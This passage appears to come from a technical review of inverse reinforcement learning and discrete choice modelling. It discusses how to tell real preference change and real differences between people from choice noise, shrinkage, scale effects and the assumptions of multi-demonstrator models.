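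These rates are too high for a person who applies a fixed rule without error, but they are compatible with a fixed preference and some choice noise. Suppose a person has an 85% probability of choosing patient A every time. That person will choose B in about 15% of sessions, and even a model that captures the preference perfectly can predict the answers to this dilemma with at most 85% accuracy.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because they are associated with difficulty, the number of features a person considers, and response time. The association with difficulty is weak evidence, because noise also makes people switch more often between nearly equal options, as in the choice surveys. A better test would compare how often people contradict themselves within a session and between sessions. The study's design allows this comparison, but its main measure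 combines both kinds of repetition.

Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person, fitted to separate sessions, agreed on about 80% of decisions. Two models of a simulated person who applied one rule with perfect consistency agreed on about 88%. More than half of the disagreement between the real person's models could therefore come from having few choices per session, and the remaining 8 percentage points or so could come from choice noise and real change together.

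How the errors develop over time gives better evidence of real change. In the larger study, a person's session models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). Keswani and colleagues also trained neural networks on each person's choices. The networks' predictions were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the people with the least stable answers and models than for the most stable group. Noise alone could cause that gap, but constant noise would not explain why the unstable group's error also grew with the number of decisions since training in three of four tests.

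If people did change, their choices do not show why. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. An AI system meant to follow their values should probably adopt the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

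### Rewards that drift or switch

Most IRL methods would average over such changes, because they fit one fixed reward. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift instead. They describe it as a sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place a reward, with weights that change over time:

reward of place s at time t = weight₁(t) × map₁(s) + weight₂(t) × map₂(s) + …

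*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a changing reward is ambiguous at every time step, so the data could not determine it without some such restriction. For a grid with 25 places and 50 time steps, two goal maps reduce the number of unknowns from 1,250 to 150. Ashwood and colleagues also assume that each weight follows a random walk, so its next value is the present one plus a small random change. They chose the typical size of these changes, which determines how quickly the reward can drift, by testing how well the model predicted trajectories left out of the fit.

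They applied the method to mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 locations. For thirsty mice, it found a water map and a home map. The reward for water was high when a mouse entered the maze, and the reward for home overtook it after about six seconds. But all 200 trajectories, from different mice and different times of night, share a single curve for each weight. The method can show how rewards change during a typical trip, but not whether one mouse wanted something different later in the night. An analyst could instead let the weights drift from session to session as a random walk, but this would bring back one of Heise's assumptions, because a random walk is a Markov process.

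Later methods let the animal switch between goals, each with its own reward. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also lets it depend on the animal's location and recent history. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent neural network, which can summarise the whole trajectory so far. This is useful when the cause of a switch builds up over time, as fatigue does. Their method detected switches well in a simulated grid where an agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, return to smooth change and allow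 several components of behaviour to be active at once, but their method can recover rewards only when states and actions are discrete.

The methods give partly different results for the mice. The 2025 switching method and Sheng and colleagues' method both identified three goals in thirsty mice: water, home and exploration. Ashwood and colleagues found only water and home in these animals, and a third map repeated the water map. However, they had selected groups of similar trajectories, so the difference may come from the data as well as the method.

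### When noise looks like a change of goal

Driver A from the first example has one fixed reward but speeds up 47% of the time, holds speed 32% of the time and slows down 21% of the time. An analyst could fit three rewards, one for each action, and let the driver switch between them at every step. This model would explain every recorded action perfectly, but it would make the driver's random choices look like constant changes in reward.

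Predicting new data normally exposes this error, because past actions do not reveal which "goal" comes next. The check works only if the model assigns the goal before it receives the action. In the maze experiment by Sheng and colleagues, the network's input at each step includes that step's action. If their test scores use the resulting goal probabilities, as the equations suggest, the network can partly fit the goal to the action it is meant to predict. That might help explain why the scores kept improving (moving closer to zero) as the researchers added goals.

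| Number of goals | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues stopped at three goals for the mice and four for the robot arm. With five or more, the robot's segments became very short and captured small adjustments of the gripper rather than recognisable goals. For the mice, they also added penalties for rapid switching. The number of goals and the frequency of switches therefore depend partly on the analyst's judgement. To check the results, researchers could simulate an agent with a single fixed reward, fit the switching model to its behaviour, and count the switches. If real animals do change goals, the model should find clearly more switches in their behaviour than in the simulated agent's.

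Allowing too little change also causes errors, because old behaviour becomes misleading. A theorem in *BECON* (2026) limits the error when an agent infers drifting preferences from the last L observations:

average error ≤ A / √L + √2 × ρ × (L + 1) / 2

A reflects the noise in the observations, and ρ here is the rate of drift. As the history gets longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows. With A = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the limit is 0.22 for 25 observations, 0.17 for 80 and 0.33 for 400. The best length depends on the rate of drift, which the analyst is usually trying to find out.

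A demonstrator who is still learning can also change their behaviour systematically while their reward stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators assumed a policy that was fixed over time. A new driver may leave a longer gap each week because they are gradually learning how long the car takes to stop, even though they wanted to avoid a collision just as much from the start. A model with a drifting reward and a fixed account of planning would represent this learning as a growing preference for distance.

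## Do demonstrators differ in what they want, or only in how well it was measured?

Suppose an analyst infers a gap weight for each of fifty drivers from one short drive each. The estimates average 1 and have a variance of 1, so about eight of the drivers get a negative weight and seem to want less distance. Part of this spread is preference heterogeneity, meaning real differences in what the drivers want. The rest is estimation noise. If the noise is unrelated to the drivers' true weights, the two variances add up:

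variance of the estimates = true variance + error variance

With a true variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 0.75, the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the estimates, and only about one driver in fifty has a true weight below zero. Fitting each driver separately therefore exaggerates how much drivers differ, especially when the records are short.

### Estimating the drivers and the population together

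A hierarchical model has two layers. First, it draws each driver's weight from a population distribution, usually a normal one with an unknown average and variance. Second, the driver's choices follow from that weight by the exponential choice rule. The analyst does not know the weight, so the probability of a driver's record is an average over all the weights the driver could have:

P(record) = average over weights w of [P(choice 1 | w) × P(choice 2 | w) × …]

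The analyst then looks for the population mean and variance of w that make all fifty records most probable. Choice modellers call this model a mixed logit and usually approximate each record's probability by averaging it over a few hundred random draws of w.

The model can separate true variance from noise only if each driver makes several choices, because a driver's weight affects all of them while the choice noise is new each time. With one choice per driver, the data can hardly separate the two, as Fiebig, Keane and colleagues point out in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2007).

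We can work out what the model does to a single driver's estimate. The best linear guess of a true weight from a noisy estimate has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the estimate. The estimate is the true weight plus unrelated noise, so the covariance is just the true variance. This gives the shrinkage factor:

shrinkage factor = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

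best guess = population average + shrinkage factor × (estimate − population average)

In the example, the factor is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25, so a driver with a separate estimate of 3 gets 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Four times as much data would divide the error variance by four, to about 0.19, and raise the factor to 0.57, so the same estimate of 3 would become 2.14. The factor is also the reliability of a single record, so the model gives a driver's own data more weight when they are more reliable.

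Shrinkage gives better guesses about individual drivers, but the guesses are too similar to one another.

| Standard deviation across drivers | Short records | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| True weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.25 | 0.38 |

To find out how much drivers differ, we should therefore use the model's estimate of the population variance, not the spread of either set of individual estimates.

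### Two sessions in one model

Suppose the drivers return a week later, and their true weights in the two sessions correlate at 0.80. With a reliability of 0.25, the separate estimates correlate at only 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

A joint model draws each driver's pair of weights, one per session, from a single distribution with a mean and a variance for each session and a correlation between sessions. The noise is independent between sessions, so it does not affect their covariance of 0.20. Dividing this covariance by the true variance of 0.25 gives the correct correlation, 0.80. Separate estimates give a correlation of only 0.20 because their variance of 1 includes the noise.

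Two sessions are enough here because the choices within each session show how noisy the estimates are, but only if the choice model describes that noise correctly. If a slow lorry affects a long run of choices in one session, the model will treat its effect as part of the driver's weight. The estimated true variance will then be too high and the estimated correlation too low.

*Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task* (Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of model to 50 students, who drew 100 cards in each of two sessions a month apart. They chose from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. The share of cards from the good decks correlated at 0.37 between sessions, and joint modelling raised this only to 0.41. A share of 100 choices has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so there was probably little noise to remove.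 The five parameters of a learning model, estimated jointly, correlated at 0.64 to 0.82 between sessions.

These figures come from the correlation that the joint model estimates. Correlating each person's two shrunken estimates from that model is simpler but misleading, because the choices from each session also help estimate the weight in the other, which pulls the two estimates together. The table shows the result for our fifty drivers.

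| True correlation between sessions | Separate estimates | Individual estimates from the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overestimation that Waltmann and colleagues found in their simulations was in the same direction. The problem is clearest when a session is missing. Four of the students did not return for their second session, and the model estimated it partly from their first, so agreement between those two sets of estimates is not evidence of stability.

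Schaaf and colleagues also tested joint modelling on simulated people whose parameters were identical in both sessions, and found correlations above 0.98. They warn that such correlations may be somewhat inflated. Their simulation could not show this because the true correlation was already 1, the maximum. Simulating people whose parameters change by a known amount would be a better test of this.

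Joint modelling can also weaken an apparent finding. In Pike and colleagues' study, people who reported less motivation and interest had slightly lower reward sensitivity in the moving-dots task (a statistically significant correlation of −0.10). When the researchers estimated the relationship inside the model, the effect was 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.427, so the data were compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. This was the only parameter that their fit recovered poorly from simulated choices.

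### When pooling produces the agreement

Shrinkage towards a group average is often called pooling. If every driver's record is equally informative, pooling each session separately moves all estimates towards the average by the same factor, so the correlation between sessions doesn't change. In Schaaf and colleagues' picture task, however, the hierarchical model raised the ICC of reward sensitivity from 0.08 to 0.42.

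One possible reason is that some people's choices are much less informative than others'. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 for half the drivers and 2.25 for the other half, while the true weights have a variance of 0.25 in both halves and don't change between sessions. The separate estimates then correlate at 0.17 between sessions. Pooling multiplies each estimate's distance from the group mean by 0.5 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, which raises the correlation to 0.43. The estimates also become more accurate, as their correlation with the true weights rises from 0.41 to 0.55.

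Shrunken estimates can make different drivers seem to want almost the same things, even when their true weights differ more. Suppose a reward has many weights, and their population averages have a variance of 1 across the weights, so that nearly everyone cares more about collisions than about comfort. As before, each weight varies between drivers with a true variance of 0.25 and is estimated with an error variance of 0.75. The typical correlation between two drivers' lists of weights is then 0.50 for the separate estimates, 0.80 for the true weights and 0.94 for the shrunken estimates.

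This effect is stronger when there is less data. A driver with no recorded choices would get the population average, so two such drivers would have identical inferred rewards. Every driver gets the average if the model estimates the population variance as zero, which can easily happen with few drivers and short records. A study that reports agreement between pooled rewards should therefore also report the estimated population variance and its uncertainty interval. If that interval runs from zero to a large value, the data do not show whether people are alike.

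Pooling can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose half the drivers are novices whose true weights average 1 higher than the experts'. If pooling keeps only a quarter of each driver's distance from one shared average, this difference shrinks to 0.25. Giving each group its own average preserves the difference but shrinks the spread within each group to a quarter. The difference would then look four times as large relative to the spread in a *t*-test on the individual estimates, so even a chance difference could appear significant. Making the group difference a parameter of the model is safer.

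### Careless or indifferent?

Even unlimited data would leave one ambiguity, between smaller weights and noisier choices. Suppose two more drivers, J and K, look one step ahead like driver A. J has A's weights of 1 on speed and 0.3 on the gap but chooses with twice the noise. K has A's noise but half A's weights, 0.5 and 0.15. In the situation from the first example, J and K both go faster with probability 40%, hold speed with 33% and go slower with 27%. Their probabilities also match in every other situation.

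The choices identify only each weight multiplied by the scale, which is the inverse of the noise. A careless driver therefore looks exactly like an attentive driver with weak preferences. Recording the same choice a thousand times would not help, because J and K would repeat their answers equally often. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe scale as the influence of the factors in the model relative to those outside it. J may therefore have a low scale because he or she is attending closely to something the analyst didn't record, rather than because of carelessness.

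If people differ in scale, all their weights rise and fall together, so the weights correlate across people. But weights can also correlate for other reasons. In Hess and Train's example of households choosing efficient appliances, those who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two weights correlate positively. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates to loans, which lowers the correlation. If the overall correlation is 0.3, we cannot tell from the choices how much of it comes from each of these causes and how much from scale.

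### The attempt to separate scale from taste

The test that Swait and Louviere published in 1993 compares the scales of two datasets, but only by assuming that the weights are otherwise the same. From 1999, Louviere and others argued that much of the apparent variation in taste within a single dataset was really variation in scale. Fiebig and colleagues proposed the generalized multinomial logit to measure both. It writes a person's weight on an attribute as

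weight = scale × average + [γ + (1 − γ) × scale] × personal deviation

The scale has a lognormal distribution, so it is always positive. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how far the scale also multiplies the personal deviation. If everyone has the same scale, the model becomes an ordinary mixed logit. If the deviations are zero, people differ only in how consistently they choose.

Fiebig and colleagues compared these models on ten sets of survey choices about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. By two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale beat the mixed logit on all ten sets. The generalized model was best on seven and the model with only scale differences on three. Scale alone accounted for 71% of the log-likelihood improvement from all kinds of heterogeneity for mobile phones and 40–66% for the medical tests, but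 only 13–23% for the other subjects. They suggest that scale varies more when the options are complicated, but had little success explaining scale by the characteristics of people or tasks.

The method also passed a test on simulated data. In 20 datasets modelled on the choices about pap smears, the true spread of the scale was 0.890 and the average estimate was 0.891. But the researchers generated these data with the generalized model itself, so the test shows that the estimation works if the model's assumptions hold. It doesn't test the assumptions themselves, which are what the dispute is about.

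### Why the attempt fails

Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the extra scale term improves the fit only because it makes the population distribution more flexible. They used 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danes, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihood of each model.

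| Distribution of the weights | No separate scale | Separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.70 | −10,257.30 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.57 | −9,367.48 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,653.97 | −9,347.30 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.84 | −9,326.45 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.70 | −9,323.86 |

Adding a separate scale improves the log-likelihood by about 300 when the weights are normal, but by less than 3 when they are correlated lognormals, so the apparent evidence that people differ in scale depends on the distribution assumed for the weights. Multiplying lognormal weights by a lognormal scale gives lognormal weights again, so the lognormal model already allows for differences in scale. Hess and Rose attribute the small remaining improvement to simulation error.

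Two of the models, with log-likelihoods of −9,326.45 and −9,326.70, describe the same distribution in different terms, so we cannot tell from the choices which description is right. The first has uncorrelated tastes and a scale that varies so much that someone one standard deviation above the median chooses more than six times as consistently as the median person. The second has no separate scale, and the logarithms of its time and cost weights correlate at about 0.75.

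These results also show why the share of the improvement due to scale is hard to interpret. In the Danish data, letting only scale vary gives 55% of the improvement from the simplest model to the one with correlated lognormal weights. Letting only the weights vary, with uncorrelated lognormal distributions, gives 93%. The two shares total 148% because both models explain much of the same variation. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that such improvements are not additive and offer their percentages only as a rough guide, so the 71% for mobile phones does not mean that 71% of the differences between people were differences in scale.

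Hess and Train extended the argument to the other models in use. A mixed logit that lets all weights correlate already allows for scale differences. With ten attributes, it has 45 correlations to estimate. The usual generalized model replaces these with a single scale parameter, which absorbs whatever correlation the data contain. Hess and Train allow that one could test whether scale is the only source of correlation by checking whether the model with the single parameter fits as well as the one with all 45 correlations. Even if it does, there may be too little data to reveal other sources.

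Some people nearly always pick the same option whatever its attributes, and the model represents this with a constant for each option. Fiebig and colleagues left these constants out of the scaling because multiplying them by the scale often made the estimates extreme. Hess and Train also object to this choice. They argue that more noise would weaken the influence of the constants too, so the parameter in this version no longer measures scale.

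The objections seem to rule out separating a random scale from random tastes using choices alone. Fiebig and colleagues themselves note that the two kinds of model are just different ways of specifying how weights vary between people. The generalized model can still usefully describe that variation, as long as nobody interprets its scale parameter as a measure of carelessness.

Hess and Rose suggest using other information, such as a separate measure of how engaged people were with the survey. *Extending the generalized multinomial logit model* instead relates scale to people's known characteristics. But if experts, for example, seemed to choose more consistently, they might just care more about the product, because stronger preferences for every attribute would have the same effect on their choices. Reaction times or eye movements could help show which drivers were paying attention, provided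 these measures do not also depend on how much the driver cares.

Ratios of weights are often enough to compare tastes because they do not depend on scale, but a model's assumptions can still distort them. If people differ only in scale but the model assumes uncorrelated weights, it exaggerates the differences in their ratios. The model with only scale differences makes the opposite error by giving everyone the same ratio. In the Danish data, its estimate for the value of an hour of travel time was 8.65 kroner, compared with 37.91 from the model without any heterogeneity.

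Most applications still treat the weights as uncorrelated, giving each its own separate distribution, according to teaching slides by the Choice Modelling Academy (2025). The Academy recommends a joint distribution, which fits better and allows for scale differences, but warns that it cannot separate those differences from differences in taste.

### What shape the population has

A mixed logit can approximate any choice model as closely as desired, but only if the analyst can choose the population distribution freely. Most analysts choose a normal distribution. In the Danish data, the uncorrelated normal model implies that about 35% of people prefer longer journeys. The lognormal model excludes such preferences and improves the log-likelihood by 201 with the same number of parameters. However, the lognormal distribution has a very long upper tail. In the correlated version of the model, the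 standard deviation of the cost weight is almost 15 times its average, so a few hypothetical people with enormous cost weights dominate the average.

Assuming a normal distribution can also hide unusual people, because its thin tails lead a hierarchical model to treat an extreme estimate as mostly noise. Fiebig and colleagues found that some people in the surveys almost always chose the option that was best on one attribute, such as the cheapest. Even with 32 choices per person about pizza delivery, the mixed logit's individual estimates looked close to normal, while the generalized model's had separate peaks for people who cared greatly about one attribute.

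The choice of distribution mattered much less for the total. Both models predicted that about 39% of people would choose an otherwise identical delivery service that charged $4 more for gourmet instead of traditional pizza. Yet only 23% of people in the mixed logit, and 20% in the generalized model, valued gourmet pizza at more than the extra $4. Choice noise can account for the gap between the share who choose the service and the share who prefer it, because people with weak preferences often choose the more expensive service anyway.

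Latent class models replace the continuous distribution with a few types of people, each with its own weights, and estimate how common each type is. The types are easy to describe, but they may not exist. Suppose half of our fifty drivers had a gap weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. This population would have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the same as the normal one in the example. With an error variance of 0.75, the two populations would be hard to tell apart even if we had a thousand drivers.

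The estimates for individual drivers can still differ. For a driver with a separate estimate of 3, they are as follows.

| Assumed population | Short record | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Two types | 1.44 | 1.50 |

In the two-type model, no driver's estimated weight can exceed 1.5, however extreme the driving. If weights actually vary continuously across drivers, the model still splits drivers into two groups and removes the differences within each. Fiebig and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that latent class models understate how much people differ. IRL methods that sort demonstrators into clusters have the same problem. If there really are two types, the normal model makes 1 the most common weight, even though no driver has that weight.

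Some latent class models add scale differences within each type. Hess and Train show that this does not remove the confound, because the scale also captures any other correlation within a type. If one type has weights of 2 and 1 and another has weights of 1 and 0.5, the first could be people with the same tastes as the second who choose more carefully, or people with stronger preferences.

No distribution is best for all data. Lenk, in *A comparison of generalized multinomial logit (GMNL) and latent class approaches*, points out that both approaches use the same choice rule and differ only in the population they assume, and treats the choice between them as empirical. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) tested five models on ten datasets. According to Hess and Train, full correlation between the weights was often unnecessary, but the need for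 it varied by dataset. An analyst should therefore try several distributions and check whether the supposed groups appear under more than one.

### A model in which everyone is the same

Before interpreting differences between people, an analyst should also fit a model that gives everyone the same weights. In the ten datasets of Fiebig and colleagues, allowing for all kinds of heterogeneity improved the log-likelihood over that model by 12–16% for mobile phones and for one survey each on pizza and holidays, and by 33–40% for the medical tests. People's choices therefore differed in consistent ways in every survey, although part of the difference may be in scale.

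With IRL, a separate neural network for each driver can fit chance details of that driver's record, so it is harder to compare individual rewards with a shared one by their fit to the training data. The comparison should use choices held out of training, preferably from another session, and include a version with one shared reward and a separate scale for each driver. If individual rewards predict no better than this version, the study has no evidence that the drivers want different things, even if their inferred rewards look very different.

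## How do inverse reinforcement learning methods combine several demonstrators?

An analyst with recordings of fifty drivers can fit one reward to all of them, a separate reward to each, or something in between. Each choice requires an assumption, made before looking at any data, about how much the drivers agree.

| Treatment | Agreement assumed in advance |
|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | Complete |
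| One reward per person, from a common distribution | Partial, to a degree the model estimates |
| Groups with one reward each | Complete within a group, none in particular between groups |
| A shared reward plus a personal or task-specific part | Complete on the shared part |

A single reward for everyone can be enough to serve the average person. Rawat and Rust report that recommendations from Google Maps' 360-million-parameter model of route preferences improved route quality by 16–24%. But researchers cannot tell from a single reward whether travellers have the same preferences.

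### Sorting trips into a fixed number of groups

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sort recorded trips into groups by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing who belongs where and refitting the groups:

1. Choose the number of groups, and give each a random reward and a share of the trips.
2. For each trip, multiply its probability under each group's reward by that group's share. Rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the trip's probability of belonging to each group.
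3. Refit each group's reward by IRL, counting each trip in proportion to its membership, and update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a trip has a probability of 0.02 under a cautious group's reward and 0.005 under a fast group's, and that the cautious group makes 40% of all trips and the fast group 60%. Multiplying each probability by the group's share gives 0.008 and 0.003, so the probability that the trip belongs to the cautious group is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.003), or about 73%.

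To test the method on human driving, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had one person imitate four drivers in a simple highway simulator. One avoided collisions and stayed on the road, one avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and the other two hit every car they could, on or off the road. The method could sort the recordings into up to six groups. Using the groups to interpret a new recording worked better than using that recording alone or pooling all the recordings into one reward. This shows that EM can separate extreme styles imitated by one person, but ordinary drivers differ much less.

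The researchers chose the number of groups by hand. In a simulated test with two kinds of walker, they allowed five groups and got two distinct policies and three duplicates, which someone still had to identify. Yang and colleagues later used expectation-maximization (EM) to group real students by how they behaved while learning. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that this work was limited to 17 discrete features and could not handle large continuous state spaces.

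### Letting the data influence the number of groups

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do not fix the number of groups. They use a Dirichlet process, in which a trip joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1 and eleven other trips form groups of six, three and two, the twelfth joins them with probabilities 6/12, 3/12 and 2/12, and starts a new group with probability 1/12. The algorithm then works like this:

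1. Propose a group for a trip using these odds. If the group is new, draw a random reward for it.
2. Move the trip if the proposed reward explains it better than the present one. If it explains it only half as well, move it with probability 50%.
3. Once every trip has had a turn, shift each group's reward slightly in a direction that makes its trips more probable, with some random variation, and accept or reject the shift by a similar rule.
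4. Repeat many times, and record how often each grouping occurs.

The analyst still assumes some level of agreement by choosing α. When α is 1, any two trips have a 50% prior probability of sharing a reward, and the expected number of groups is about 3 for 12 trips and 5 for 120.

Choi and Kim tested the method on the video game *Mario Bros*, with three runs by each of four players. The table shows the group the method assigned to each run. The group numbers are arbitrary. I added the last two rows, which count how often pairs of runs ended up in the same group.

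| Player | Choi and Kim | EM, up to 4 groups | EM, up to 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects coins and kills enemies | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Collects coins only | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Kills enemies only | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Avoids both | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| **Same player, same group** | 8 of 12 pairs | 8 of 12 pairs | 8 of 12 pairs |
| **Different players, same group** | 3 of 54 pairs | 13 of 54 pairs | 13 of 54 pairs |

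All three versions are equally consistent across each player's runs, and only the comparison between players shows that Choi and Kim's method is better. Their method also splits the runs of the player who only kills enemies into two groups, whose rewards differ mainly in how strongly they discourage collecting coins (−1.00 and −0.42). With three runs per player, we can't tell whether this player's aims varied or the method was too sensitive to one unusual run.

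EM can perform poorly even when given the correct number of groups. In a simulation with three kinds of driver, EM with a limit of three found only 2.2 groups on average, and its rewards led to an average loss of 4.53 in return. With a limit of six, it found 3.1 groups and the loss was 0.89. The loss was 0.52 when every trip was fitted separately and 0.35 with Choi and Kim's method. Choi and Kim attribute EM's poor results to its settling on a grouping that small changes cannot improve. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) addresses this problem by first clustering the trips by their features, which gives EM a better starting point than random rewards.

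*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) goes further by grouping all the trajectories before inferring any reward. A neural network learns a compact summary of each trajectory, the paper's algorithm links trajectories with similar summaries, and clusters that stay stable at different levels of detail become the groups. In tests with 3, 6 and 12 kinds of behaviour, this gave better groups and rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier method that must be given the number of groups. However, the method may separate people who share a reward but behave differently because their conditions differ, such as one driver on ice and another on dry asphalt.

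### One reward and one skill level per person

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give every demonstrator a reward and a number c, the inverse of the choice noise, which measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Their simplest algorithm works by trial:

1. Draw a possible population, meaning a distribution of rewards and a distribution of c.
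2. Draw a reward and a value of c for each demonstrator from that population.
3. Calculate how probable each demonstrator's recorded actions would be.
4. Multiply these probabilities together to get a weight for the whole draw, and average the rewards over many draws using these weights.

This model is hierarchical, so it pulls the rewards inferred from short records towards one another. A draw gets a high weight only if it suits all the demonstrators at once, which will rarely happen with fifty drivers. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest that samplers that improve a draw gradually may be more efficient.

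One way to separate skill from reward is to require each person's rewards to add up to 1 across states. This removes differences in overall size but doesn't fully separate the two. Suppose one driver has skill c = 1 and rewards of 0.9 for a long gap and 0.1 for a short one, while another has c = 2 and rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. The difference between the two rewards, multiplied by c, is 0.8 for both drivers, so they make identical choices. The prior, not the data, determines whether the second driver counts as more skilled or as caring less about the gap.

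### A constant part and a known part

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers one person doing many tasks and splits the reward into a constant part and a task-specific part. For a driver, the constant part might be courtesy to pedestrians, and the task-specific part might be a reward for parking. The analyst knows the task-specific part and tries to infer the constant part.

If the analyst can choose the tasks, a binary search is enough to estimate the reward that stays constant across them. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero, and the task adds a known bonus for staying. The constant reward plus the bonus must be at least zero if the person stays, and at most zero if the person moves. The next task sets the bonus to test the midpoint of the reward's remaining range. Ten tasks narrow a range from −1 to 1 down to a width of about 0.002,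 and each task can test all the states at once.

The method resembles a choice survey that varies the price until people change their choice. The known bonus provides a unit for measuring the constant part, as money does for willingness to pay. The method assumes that people never choose wrongly, so a single careless choice would permanently confine the search to the wrong half.

When the analyst cannot choose the tasks, the algorithm keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. If its behaviour is clearly worse than the person's would have been, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. That demonstration rules out about half the region, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid. The number of such mistakes is at most

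2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown weights and ε the loss the person will tolerate. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes for two weights, but about 119,000 for 99. Few mistakes do not mean that the reward is known. If the same task keeps coming up, the algorithm can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more.

### What different circumstances add

Two people who share a reward can reveal more of it together than either could alone, provided their circumstances differ. Cao and colleagues start from a formula for the reward. With the choice noise σ set to 1, it is

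reward(s, a) = log P(a in s) + V(s) − γ × mean V(next state)

The recorded actions give the probabilities P, but the state values V are unknown. If two people share the reward, the right-hand side must be the same for both of them for every state and action, so each state-action pair gives one equation connecting their state values.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, and stack the results for all actions. T(a) is the table of transition probabilities for that action, and I is the identity matrix. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

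rank of the stacked matrix = 2 × number of states − 1

The rank is the number of independent equations. Each state has two unknown values, one for each person. The −1 is there because choices can never reveal a constant added to all rewards.

In the earlier example, a driver chooses between a short and a long gap at every step. Driver L has a discount factor of 0.9, and driver M, who is more impatient, has one of 0.5. The rank is 3, as two states require, but it would be only 2 if both discount factors were 0.9. The table shows how M helps to distinguish a reward of 1 for each long gap from the shaped version used earlier, computed with γ = 0.9.

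| Shared reward | L chooses a long gap | M chooses a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending a step with a long gap | 73% | 73% |
| The same reward, shaped | 73% | 5% |

Demonstrator L behaves the same way under both rewards because the shaping term cancels at L's discount factor. The term doesn't cancel at demonstrator M's discount factor, so M's choices show which reward is right.

The circumstances must also differ enough. In this example, M's log-odds of choosing a long gap depend on the potential multiplied by the difference between the discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds changes the inferred potential by 0.25. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes it by 10. Cao and colleagues likewise warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer.

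Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does, the reward can't be fully identified however many people the analyst observes. For example, a driver who gets a bonus for every minute of rain will drive the same way as one who doesn't, because neither can affect the weather.

A partly identified reward can still be useful. In a simulated grid with 400 states and changing wind, observing more than four experts revealed nothing more about the reward, but the inferred reward produced the right behaviour under new wind conditions. In a model of company investment, also with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features identified it exactly.

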